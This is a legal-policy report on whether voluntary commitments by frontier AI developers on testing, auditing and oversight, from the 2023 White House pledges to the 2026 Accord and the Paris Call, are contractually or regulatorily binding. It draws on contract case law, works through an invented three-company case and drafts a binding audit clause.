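# When voluntary agreements among AI developers on oversight of frontier models are legally binding

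## What AI developers have agreed, and what "binding" means

Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have signed or announced commitments on how they will test these models, who may examine them and when they will withhold one. Governments and the press call these commitments voluntary because no law required the companies to make them.

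"Voluntary" describes only how a promise came about, so a voluntary promise can be legally binding. People take out mortgages voluntarily, and the bank can still repossess the house if they default. An undertaking is binding if breaking it lets someone obtain a legal consequence, such as a fine from a public agency or a court order sought by a rival that kept the same promise. Critical news coverage is not a legal consequence, even if it does the signatory serious harm.

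### Three meanings of one word

On 29 September 2026, executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), a one-page document on controls and audits. The Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but describes it as not legally enforceable. The Accord could be morally binding without being legally enforceable, because people use "binding" in at least three senses.

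In the moral or reputational sense, a company that breaks its word loses trust with customers, staff, investors and politicians, and nobody can order it to do anything. It is tempting to treat this as worth nothing. Yet governments and companies do sometimes refuse to sign texts that carry no penalty. Britain and the United States both declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit of February 2025, as the British defence think tank RUSI recounts in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, and Britain complained that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the White House event in September 2026 and did not sign the Accord. If a signature cost nothing, it would be hard to explain Britain's refusal at least. (The executives may have had other reasons, or no invitation to sign.)

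That is evidence about the moment of signing, and much weaker evidence about what a signatory does a year later, when a rival is about to launch. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the University of Ottawa's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, told Global News in November 2026 that he did not object to the content of the latest international declaration on AI safety, but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow it up, because "it hasn't worked before."

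The contractual sense is narrower and stronger. A contract is an agreement that a court will enforce. The people or companies that make it are its parties, and generally only a party can sue on it, and only against another party. Someone becomes a party by signing or by showing in some other way that they agree to take on the duty. Courts in common-law countries, such as England and the United States, usually also look for consideration, which means that each side gives or promises something in exchange. The injured party can ask the court for money, or sometimes for an order that the other side do what it promised. It does not need a regulator's help or have to show that the public was in danger.

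In the regulatory sense, "binding" means that an authority can act whether or not the company agrees. Lawyers call the power to decide or to punish "jurisdiction". A private arbitrator has consent-based jurisdiction, which covers only those who agreed to arbitration, and only within the terms they agreed. A tax office has compulsory jurisdiction, which doesn't depend on consent. A company can often resign from a private scheme, after which much of the scheme's power over it lapses, but it cannot escape a tax office's jurisdiction by withdrawing consent.

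An agreement can be binding in one of these senses but not in another. If a company advertises a promise and does not keep it, a regulator with deception authority, meaning the power to act against misleading statements by businesses, may investigate even if no court would treat the promise as a contract. Two companies can also have a valid contract about model testing that no public body has the power to enforce.

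News reports rarely distinguish between the senses of "binding". In early December 2026 the White House task force on AI and the Accord's signatories agreed dates for carrying out parts of it. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which wrote of "official deadlines" under a "nonbinding accord". LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, written for a professional association of privacy lawyers and managers, cites the same Semafor report but calls the deadlines "binding". LaCasse added that nobody knew what repercussions, if any, a company would face for missing one. Such a deadline may well be official, and a company may feel real pressure to meet it, but it is binding only in the moral sense until someone can point to a person or body able to act on a missed date.

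### The undertakings since 2023

In July 2023 the Biden administration brought seven AI companies to the White House, where they promised to have their models tested before release by their own staff and by outsiders, to share information about risks with governments and with one another, and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content and to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limits. The White House presented these pledges as a step towards law. In its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, it announced that the administration would also develop an executive order and pursue legislation.

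Sixteen companies went further, on paper, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework and set thresholds at which the risks from a model would become intolerable. In the extreme case, a company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Of all the joint undertakings so far, this comes closest to a promise to hold a model back. Its weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds and can change them, which makes it hard to show that a company has crossed one. Governments did not later add any force to the commitments. In the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, which Britain and the United States declined to sign, the signatories merely "note the voluntary commitments" from the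 earlier summits.

The next agreement had no government in it. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 all of its member firms signed an agreement on exchanging information, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* recounts how the firms' experts and lawyers worked out its scope over the preceding year. It covers three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* lists with examples:

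- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) or poisoned training data;
- threats, such as attempts to get at a model or manipulate it without authorisation;
- capabilities of concern in the models themselves.

The same document contrasts information sharing with incident reporting, which usually goes one way, from a company to an authority, within a set time after something goes wrong.

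The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes a "voluntary agreement that enables signatories to share information". If the agreement's own clauses likewise allow sharing but don't require it, a signatory that keeps a discovery to itself may not be in breach. A signatory that leaks what another told it in confidence could be. An information-sharing agreement can therefore be a binding contract without requiring anyone to share information.

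After the Accord of September 2026 came the Paris Call for AI safety and security, on 9 November. This one mixes governments, companies and civil-society groups in a single text, and the governments made promises too. The fullest account of its contents is ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers undertook to:

- inform the public about the capabilities, limits and known risks of their systems;
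- make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate them;
- set up ways of interrupting a system's operation;
- strengthen their internal oversight.

Governments committed to clarifying who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, and they plan confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks. All signatories agreed to work towards a common evaluation framework, with attention to malicious use in cyberattacks and in nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and to loss of control over AI systems. They would publish the non-sensitive results in a common public repository and warn one another earlier about serious incidents.

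Reports differ on who signed. The French presidency listed the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary as attending, but dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* names only six countries as signatories, and none of those four is among them. The Canadian prime minister's office gave the same six, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). Global News counts Japan among the initial endorsers, but the other two reports do not. Google and Meta signed the Accord but not the Paris Call, as BetaKit points out, and Microsoft did the reverse.

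The Dumfries House Principles of 4 December 2026 are looser still. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations, published them. In the version reproduced in ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026), most of the ten are statements of value: AI should serve people and the environment, power should be accountable, AI should widen access to good work and education, and its benefits and burdens should fall fairly. Two are closer to instructions for developers. One calls for rigorous tests of capabilities that could cause grave or irreversible harm, and the other would keep human responsibility in decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone medical care or liberty. Neither specifies a tester, a deadline or a standard, and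 the document's stated aim is to offer values and limits without prescribing a system of regulation.

Reports also differ on whether the companies signed the Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft as signatories. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* says the companies agreed to them, and Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* says company representatives were present when the foundation published them. A court would distinguish between attending, agreeing and signing, so a drafter who wants a binding text should make clear which of them took place.

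| Undertaking | Date | Signatories | Subject | Stated enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; more joined later | Testing before release, security, public reporting | None; the White House promised an executive order and legislation to follow |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at launch, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | Safety frameworks, risk thresholds, holding back models in the extreme case | None beyond each company's own governance and public reporting |
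| Frontier Model Forum agreement | March 2025 | All member firms of the Forum | Exchange of information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities | None made public |
| The Accord | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, outside audit, board oversight | None; not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway; Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia; four civil-society groups | Independent evaluation, incident warnings, responsibilities of each actor | None; "non-binding" according to Global News |
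| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December 2026 | Reports differ; LaCasse lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among others | Ten principles for responsible development | None reported; binding nature "unclear" according to LaCasse |

The entries in the last column are much alike, but they do not all rest on the same evidence. For the Paris Call, Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué contained neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions. For the Forum's agreement, the entry may only mean that the companies kept their terms private, as companies usually do with contracts.

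### Who promises what to whom

A table of signatories hides something that matters a good deal in court, namely the direction in which each promise runs.

In an agreement among companies, each developer makes promises to the others, so a breach wrongs the other developers, and they are the natural ones to complain. The Forum's agreement is of this kind. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a self-regulatory body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and from what is publicly known, its rules would also be of this kind.

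Parallel pledges to a government can look like promises between companies, but they work differently. In 2023 seven companies each told the White House that they would test their models, but that does not mean they promised one another anything. If Meta had skipped its tests, Amazon would have had trouble showing that it was entitled to sue, and the White House would have had trouble showing what it had given Meta in exchange. The Accord, a single document with six signatories, raises the same difficulty. The Paris Call is harder to classify because governments, companies and civil-society groups all signed one text, and it is unclear which of them could claim that a given promise was made to them in particular.

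A contract between one developer and one evaluator is the least visible arrangement and probably the easiest to enforce. A testing organisation agrees to examine a model, and the developer agrees to provide access, usually with terms on confidentiality and payment. Some developers agree to host an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing access similar to an employee's. If the developer ends access earlier than agreed, the evaluator can sue, as any other supplier could. But the evaluator can enforce only the terms of its own contract, which need not include any promise about when the developer will release the model.

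These arrangements are often layered. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that under the Accord the companies committed to working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but not to a common auditor or a single method of testing. A company that hires an auditor to honour that commitment will ordinarily sign a contract, which can be enforceable even though the pledge is not.

### An invented case

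None of the published undertakings is precise enough to illustrate every legal question, so this report uses an invented case with fictional companies.

Developers A, B and C sign a two-page document. Each promises to give a named evaluator 30 days' access, before release, to any model above a stated threshold. Each also promises not to release the model if the evaluator finds a danger on an agreed list. B later finishes a model above the threshold, gives the evaluator access, and releases the model 9 days later.

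B gave the evaluator 21 fewer days of access than it promised, and that breach looks simple to establish. It is harder to tell whether B also broke its promise about release. If the evaluator had found no listed danger by the ninth day, nobody can say whether it would have found one by the thirtieth. By cutting access short, B may have made it impossible to prove that it broke the release promise, which the public would care about most.

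Whatever the document's legal status, A and C can publicly accuse B of cheating, and B's customers and staff can draw their own conclusions. The evaluator is named in the document but did not sign it, so it is doubtful that it can take action against B unless it also has its own contract with B. The document alone gives a public authority no power over B; the authority would need a statute that covers what B did. A and C are the obvious candidates to sue B, since B made its promises to them, but they can do so only if the document amounts to a contract.

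## Deciding whether a document is a contract

To decide whether A, B and C's two pages are a contract, courts in England and the United States would look for four things: outward signs that the parties intended a legal commitment, consideration, terms certain enough to apply, and signatures from people who can commit their companies. If one is missing, there is normally no contract, though someone who acted in reliance on a promise may have a weaker claim. The title does not settle the question, since companies have made contracts by exchanging emails and have signed formal documents that were not binding.

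In the United States, state judges have made most of contract law case by case, so no single text contains it. The usual summary is the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, published in 1981 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, academics and practising lawyers. State courts often follow the Restatement, although it is not a statute. The section numbers below refer to it.

### Intention to be bound

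Courts judge intention by what the parties communicated to one another. A signatory that privately believed the document was only for show can still be bound by it.

The UK Supreme Court applied this rule in *RTS v Molkerei* (2010). RTS had started building packaging equipment for the dairy company Müller while the two were still negotiating. Their draft contract was to have no effect until both had signed and exchanged copies, which they never did. The court still held that they had a contract, because they had agreed the important terms, RTS had done substantial work, Müller had paid for some of it, and a reasonable observer would have concluded that they had dropped the requirement to sign. A developer that acts for a year as if an unsigned evaluation agreement were in force also risks being bound by it.

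Parties who don't want their agreement to be legally enforceable can say so in an honour clause. The leading English case is *Rose and Frank v Crompton* (House of Lords, 1924). An American distributor and two English paper manufacturers had recorded their trading arrangement in a document to which they would "honourably pledge themselves", and which stated that it was not a legal agreement and that no court would have jurisdiction over it. When the manufacturers ended the arrangement early, the distributor could not enforce it. The distributor could enforce the orders the manufacturers had already accepted, because each was an ordinary contract of sale. Similarly, a developer's contract with its auditor would still be enforceable if the developer's pledge was binding in honour only.

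Under section 21 of the Restatement, which states the American position, parties can form a contract without having thought about legal consequences, but making clear that they want none can prevent one. Silence on this point therefore tends to help the person suing. English courts reach a similar result by presuming that businesses intend their agreements to be enforceable, so a company that denies this intention has to prove it was absent. That presumption fits a supply agreement much better than a document signed at a political event.

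### Something in exchange

Under section 71, a promise is supported by consideration if the person making it sought something in return and the other side gave it in exchange for the promise. The thing given in return can be another promise, so no money has to change hands.

Mutual promises among rivals can be consideration. A developer that waits 30 days before a release worries that a competitor will launch first. If A promises to wait because B and C promise the same, each gives its own restraint in exchange for theirs. Courts do not usually ask whether a bargain was fair, so it would not matter if A were further from finishing a model than B.

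Pledges to a government usually lack this structure. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), which sets out the Biden-era pledges in full, the companies "intend" their commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. That gives the pledges a rough duration, but the government didn't promise those regulations in return. The companies may well have hoped that their pledges would lead to lighter rules, but that hope is only a motive, and a contract requires an exchange. The answer could be different if an agency had offered, say, classified information about threats in return for access to a model. That would be a recognisable bargain, provided that the official making the offer had the power to do so.

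Under English law, a company's promise is enforceable even if the company got nothing for it, as long as the promise is made in a deed, a document executed with certain formalities. Many American states no longer give a seal this effect, so a drafter there should state in the text what the company gets in return for its promise.

A promise can also fail as consideration because it commits the promisor to nothing. "We will test our models whenever we consider it appropriate" leaves the company free never to test, and lawyers call such a promise illusory. Section 77 covers promises that let the promisor choose what to do when one of the options requires nothing of it. This is a problem for AI commitments because companies like to keep control over definitions. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the Accord leaves the companies free to define the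 scope and scale of their own oversight. Wheeler's objection is about policy, but that kind of freedom can also make a promise illusory. The movable risk thresholds in the Seoul commitments of 2024 are open to the same objection.

A promise can be binding even if it leaves some discretion to the party making it. In *Mattei v Hopper* (1958), a property developer had agreed to buy land if he could find tenants on leases that satisfied him. The seller argued that this was no commitment, but the California Supreme Court disagreed because the developer had to judge in good faith whether he was satisfied. A promise to withhold a model "if our safety committee concludes that it is dangerous" could be binding for the same reason. It would be a weak promise, though, because a claimant would have to show that the committee's conclusion was dishonest, which is much harder than showing that it was wrong.

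### Terms certain enough to apply

Section 33 requires terms certain enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken the promise and what remedy would be appropriate. Judges will fill small gaps, for instance by adding a reasonable time for performance. They are less willing to supply the main terms of a deal, and they may take a large gap as a sign that the parties had not finished negotiating.

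AI developers often leave large gaps in their agreements on purpose and agree to keep discussing the missing terms, because nobody knows what a good test for a dangerous capability will look like in two years. Whether such an "agreement to agree" has any legal effect depends heavily on which law governs it.

The leading American analysis comes from Pierre Leval, a federal trial judge in New York, in *Teachers v Tribune* (1987). He described two kinds of binding preliminary agreement. In the first, the parties have settled every term and are only waiting for lawyers to write up the contract, so they must perform the whole deal. In the second, they have settled the main terms and committed themselves to negotiate the rest in good faith. They don't have to reach a final deal, but neither side may abandon the talks in bad faith or insist on conditions that contradict the settled terms. Teachers,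 an insurer, had made the second kind of agreement to lend the media company Tribune $76 million. After interest rates fell, Tribune refused to go ahead unless it could account for the loan in a particular way, a condition that was not in the agreement. Leval held that Tribune had broken its duty to negotiate in good faith.

*SIGA v PharmAthene* shows how much it can cost to breach a duty to negotiate in good faith. SIGA, which owned a promising smallpox drug, and PharmAthene, another biotechnology company, drew up a term sheet for a licence, marked "Non Binding Terms". They then signed separate, binding contracts in which they promised that, if their planned merger failed, they would negotiate a licence in good faith in accordance with that term sheet. The merger failed, the drug's prospects improved, and SIGA demanded far better terms. In 2013 the Delaware Supreme Court held that SIGA had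 acted in bad faith, and that PharmAthene could recover its lost profits if it proved that the two would otherwise have reached a deal. PharmAthene proved this, and the trial court awarded it about $113 million, which interest and costs brought to roughly $195 million. The Supreme Court upheld the award in 2015.

English law has taken the opposite view. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the House of Lords refused to enforce an agreement to negotiate in good faith over the sale of a photographic processing business. Lord Ackner reasoned that each side in a negotiation is entitled to pursue its own interest and to withdraw, and that a court could not police a duty to do otherwise. But an agreement not to negotiate with anyone else for a fixed period can bind, because a judge can tell when someone has broken it.

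If several developers signed a clause saying they "shall negotiate in good faith a common testing standard by 30 June", it would probably be unenforceable under English law. Under Delaware law, a developer that deliberately obstructed the talks could be liable, but the other signatories would struggle to prove losses like PharmAthene's because a safety standard doesn't generate profits.

### Authority to sign

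A company is a party to an agreement only if the person who signed had the power to commit it. The board may have given that power expressly. The signer may also have apparent authority, which means that the company's own conduct led the other side to believe the signer had the power. Chief executives can usually sign ordinary business contracts through apparent authority. A promise to keep a flagship product off the market is less ordinary, so a careful counterparty would ask to see a board resolution.

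OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the Accord for the company, which is probably unobjectionable. But one of the Accord's steps is for each company to set up an independent committee of its board. Under Delaware law, for example, a board appoints its own committees, so an executive who promises one is promising something the board has to do. There is also some doubt about which of Musk's companies is meant. He signed for xAI, but the Singapore broadcaster CNA (2026) lists SpaceX instead of xAI among the companies at the December meeting. A drafter can avoid this kind of doubt by using each company's full registered name and providing for what happens after a merger.

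### Reliance as a fallback, and Musk's case against OpenAI

Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, someone who acted on a promise can sometimes enforce it without having given anything in exchange. Section 90 of the Restatement of Contracts requires that the promisor reasonably expected the promise to lead to action, that it did so, and that enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. If developer C held back a finished model for a month because developer B had publicly promised to do the same, C might use this argument even if the document was not a contract.

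Promissory estoppel is a poor substitute for a contract. The claimant still needs a reasonably clear promise, and "companies should test their models" is unlikely to be enough. An honour clause makes reliance look unreasonable. A court may also limit the remedy to what justice requires, which often means repaying the claimant's wasted costs but not its expected profits. In *SIGA*, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected the estoppel claim because the parties had a contract covering the same promise. English law is narrower still. In *Combe v Combe* (1951), the Court of Appeal held that this kind of estoppel can be used as a defence to a claim but cannot create a new right to sue.

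Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it tens of millions of dollars, sued it in a California state court in February 2024. He alleged that OpenAI had broken a "Founding Agreement" to remain a non-profit and share its technology openly, and he pleaded promissory estoppel as an alternative. No single signed document of that name existed. Musk pieced the agreement together from emails among the founders and the company's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI replied that there was no such agreement. Musk withdrew the case in June 2024, before the court had ruled on whether the agreement existed, and brought a new one in federal court that August.

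In March 2025 federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's lawsuit continued. She considered it debatable whether the emails and public posts amounted to a contract or a charitable trust. By the trial in spring 2026, Musk's remaining claims were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the jury did not have to decide whether a contract existed. In May the jury found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding, and Musk said he would appeal.

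The trial therefore left open whether a company's founding statements can form a contract with a donor, so it does not support the claim that courts have held such statements to be unenforceable. It does show that relying on emails can be expensive. Musk spent more than two years litigating a question that a one-page signed agreement could have settled, and he lost because he filed his claims too late.

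### The Accord, clause by clause

National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the Accord has no penalties, supervising agency or certification process, but a contract needs none of these, and their absence mostly shows that the Accord is not regulation. Whether it is a contract depends on its wording, which press accounts have tended to make sound more binding. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* says that the document "mandates" four layers of controls and that companies "must" carry them out, while The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reports the companies as saying they "would" do so.

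The sentence that introduces the four layers is softer, reading "we believe each company should implement" them, as quoted in Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Connor Martin, who wrote the article, was deputy director of the US government committee that vets foreign investments, where his team negotiated agreements that by law had to be enforceable. He writes that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody can prove such statements false. A similar legal objection is that "we believe" reports an opinion, which a signatory that never hires an auditor may still hold, and "should" expresses a view about how companies ought to behave. That view also concerns companies in general. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's briefing, notes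 that the text purports to be on behalf of everyone who trains or deploys frontier models, most of whom never signed.

Martin finds one exception to the soft language, the statement that the companies "will meet regularly" to establish standards and best practices. "Will" is a word of promise. But the interval is missing, and so is any duty to agree on a standard once the companies have met. An English court would probably see an agreement to keep talking, as in *Walford*. Leval's approach in *Teachers* would not help a claimant much either, because the signatories had not settled the main terms of any standard. (Crowell & Moring also see a competition-law risk in rivals meeting to set standards.)

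The Accord's last sentence is a better candidate for a binding promise than Martin allows. In both Republic World's and The Western Journal's versions, it ends with "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which describes a commitment by the signatories themselves. A claimant's lawyer would start there and argue that "this" refers to the four layers.

The surrounding words make that reading difficult. The same sentence opens "Regardless of whether this is required of companies", and the one before it suggests that codifying the steps in law may make sense "over time". The signatories evidently did not think they were already under a legal duty, although companies can promise by contract what no statute requires. According to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), Trump stood beside the executives at the White House, before releasing the text, and called the agreement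 "morally binding" when a reporter asked whether it was binding in any way. His answer is direct evidence only of how one signatory saw the document. Still, a reasonable observer who heard it, and heard no executive correct him, would not have concluded that the six companies had acquired the right to sue one another.

An exchange of promises is also missing. According to Republic World, the controls are meant to give each company, its customers and the public confidence. Nothing in the quoted wording shows that one company made its promise in return for another's. A claimant could cite two pieces of weak evidence for a bargain: the title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and a remark by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that developers were "moving together as one", quoted in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

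Critics have focused on vagueness. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky objects that the pledge neither defines "alignment" and "robust internal controls" nor proposes a way to measure them. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall objects that firms can define safety on their own terms. They are right about the first layer, but the other layers are more mixed.

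| Step in the Accord | What a court could establish | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Robust internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment | Whether a company had any controls | What "robust" and "alignment" mean |
| Internal team to check the controls and see that problems are fixed | Whether the team existed | Its powers, and how quickly it must act |
| Independent external auditor or evaluator | Whether the company had engaged one | Who qualifies, what they test and how often |
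| Independent committee of the board | Whether the board had appointed one | Who counts as independent, and how often it receives reports |
| Regular meetings on standards and best practices | Whether the companies had met | How often, and whether they must agree on anything |

If a signatory had engaged no auditor at all, a judge could say so without a definition of alignment. Section 33 might therefore be satisfied for a complete failure to carry out the third or fourth layer, but not for a half-hearted attempt. Better definitions alone would not turn the Accord into a contract, because it would still lack a promise that the signatories meant to be enforceable and an exchange to support it. (A regulator that treats it as a public statement would not need to find a contract.)

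### The dates announced in December

According to CNA's report, the White House announced deadlines for several of these steps on 3 December 2026. By 31 December, the companies were to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they were to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each company was to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance with the Accord.

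The verbs used for the commitments differ in strength. The White House wrote that the companies "will aim to" have the board committees meet, so a company that schedules a meeting in January and then postpones it has arguably still kept its commitment. The White House used firmer language for the minimum standards, writing that the signatories "committed to having" them in place. In the sentence about the team and the auditor, "agreed to" is CNA's own wording, outside the quotation marks, so it is an unsafe basis for a legal argument.

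The dates fill one gap, because a court can tell whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December. The word "compliance" also suggests that the White House regards the Accord as something a company can fail to meet. But the announcement is a government's account of a meeting, so a claimant would need to show what the company representatives said there and that they had authority to commit their companies. An oral agreement can be a contract without new signatures, but the lack of an exchange probably prevents this one from being binding. According to Semafor, as quoted by Political Wire, the task force's chairs and the company leaders agreed on the deadlines together. That looks like another set of parallel pledges to a government, with nothing reported about what the government would give in return.

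It also wouldn't change much if all six companies met every deadline. In *RTS*, the parties' conduct counted as evidence of a contract because one was building machines and the other was paying for them. A company that hires an auditor on time may only be keeping a promise it regards as voluntary.

### A clause that would bind

The third layer is the easiest to repair. In the Accord, each company should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls are operating as intended. A binding version might read:

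> Each Party makes the following promise in exchange for the same promise from every other Party. By 31 March 2027, it shall sign a contract with an auditor listed in Schedule 1. That contract shall require the auditor to test, at least once every twelve months, whether the controls listed in Schedule 2 work as described there. The Party shall send the auditor's name to every other Party within ten days of signing. The Parties intend this clause to be legally binding, and California law governs it.

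The opening sentence supplies the exchange. "Shall" replaces "should", and the final sentence covers the intention to be legally bound and the differences between legal systems. Schedule 1 stops a company from choosing a friendly consultant and calling it independent. Schedule 2 is the hardest part, because the parties have to write down what their controls are meant to do before anyone can test them. If each company could rewrite its own part of Schedule 2 at will, its promise would again be close to illusory, so changes should require the other parties' consent. An officer with board approval should sign for each company.

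Nobody signed this agreement at the White House, probably because six companies would have had to agree on a list of auditors, describe their internal controls to their competitors, and give those competitors a right to sue.

### Whether A, B and C have a contract

A, B and C's document is closer to this clause than to the Accord. Each company "promises" to give access and not to release a dangerous model. Because they are businesses dealing with one another and their document has no honour clause, a court would probably find that they intended to be legally bound. The terms are also fairly certain, with a named evaluator, a 30-day period, a stated threshold and an agreed list of dangers. "Access" may need some interpretation, but B can hardly argue that 9 days satisfies the 30-day term.

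B could always have avoided the duty by keeping its models below the threshold, but that should not make its promise illusory. Staying below the threshold would also have been a sacrifice, and one that A and C had reason to want.

B's best argument is that the three companies did not exchange promises. If the document only lists the promises, B can say that it made its own to the public and would have done so even if A and C had promised nothing. A and C would answer with evidence from the negotiations, such as an email in which B agreed to sign only if the others did. With evidence like that, and signatures from officers who had authority, A, B and C have a contract, unless competition law makes it void. B breached that contract on the day it cut off the evaluator's access.

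A small change in the facts can change the result. If A, B and C had added a line saying the document was binding in honour only, A and C would have no contract claim, even though B had behaved the same way.

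## Deciding who is bound: signatories, outsiders and public authorities

Normally, only the parties to a contract can sue or be sued on it, a rule called privity of contract. The main exceptions let an outsider enforce a promise made by one of the parties. Two companies can almost never impose a duty on a third that has not agreed to it, because otherwise any two companies could write rules for their competitors.

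### Which company in the group signed

Large developers are groups of companies, and the law treats each company as a separate person. Google LLC, for instance, is a subsidiary of Alphabet Inc. If only one of them signs an agreement, the other is not bound by it. Courts sometimes disregard this separation, but usually only when someone has abused it, for example to commit fraud.

Suppose that B had transferred its finished model to a sister company, B2, and B2 had released it on the ninth day. B could say that it had released nothing. A and C would answer that B had arranged the release to get around its promise, and they might win, but their case would be easier if the agreement had a clause covering affiliates (companies under common control). In the usual clause, each signatory promises not to release such a model and to ensure that none of its affiliates does. B2 would still not be a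 party, but its release would put B in breach.

A contract can be worded to cover companies other than the one that signs it, as in the arbitration clause that Waffle House's job applicants signed. The clause, reproduced in a footnote to the U.S. Supreme Court's *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002), covered disputes about employment with Waffle House "or any subsidiary or Franchisee" and made the arbitrator's decision binding on both sides' "successors and assigns". The drafter needed both phrases because a subsidiary may already exist when the parties sign, while a successor appears only through a later transaction.

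What happens to B's promise in a takeover depends on how the buyer structures the deal:

- If B merges into another company and ceases to exist, the surviving company takes over B's contracts and liabilities under Delaware's merger statute.
- If the buyer purchases B's shares, B keeps its contract, but the rest of the buyer's group does not become a party. The buyer can then train the next model in a different subsidiary.
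- If the buyer purchases only assets, such as the model weights and the computers, it usually leaves B's duties behind unless it agrees to take them on.

When a signatory sells a covered model in an asset sale, the buyer acquires the model but the signatory's promise about it stays with the signatory. Drafters can prevent this by forbidding signatories to transfer a covered model until the recipient has signed the agreement.

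### What a board can promise

Even when the right company has signed, its directors may doubt that they can let competitors influence when it releases a product. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where section 141(a) of the corporation statute puts the board in charge of the business. Directors also owe duties of care and loyalty to the company and its stockholders.

A worried director would cite *Omnicare v NCS Healthcare*, a 2003 decision of the Delaware Supreme Court. NCS, a struggling pharmacy company, had agreed to merge with Genesis. Its board promised to hold a stockholder vote on the merger even if the board stopped recommending it, and two stockholders who together held a majority of the votes bound themselves to vote for it. When a rival, Omnicare, made a better offer, stockholder approval of the Genesis merger was already certain. The court held, by three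 votes to two, that NCS could not guarantee approval in this way without a "fiduciary out", a clause that lets a board withdraw when its duties require it.

*Omnicare* was about the sale of an entire company. Boards bind their successors whenever they sign a long lease or accept conditions on a loan, and those contracts are ordinarily valid. A promise to wait 30 days before releasing one product looks much more like a loan condition than the merger in *Omnicare*.

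The more recent case concerned the investment bank Moelis & Company. When it went public in 2014, it agreed not to take major decisions without the approval of its founder, Ken Moelis. A pension fund bought shares that November but did not sue until March 2023, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). In February 2024 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, held various provisions of the agreement invalid under section 141(a). The judge distinguished them from ordinary commercial contracts, which may restrict a board severely without taking over the company's management.

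Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18), which allows companies to make such contracts with current or prospective stockholders despite section 141(a) (Mondaq, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*). The new section took effect on 1 August 2024 and did not apply to the pending case. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Chancery ruling because the fund had sued too late. Delay would have been no defence if the provisions had been void from the start, so the court had to decide whether they were void or only voidable. The test was whether the company had any lawful way of achieving the same result (O'Connell and Lagoumis, *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters’ Pension Fund*, 2026). It did, so the provisions were only voidable. The court did not decide whether they were valid (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s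 Ruling in Moelis*, 2026).

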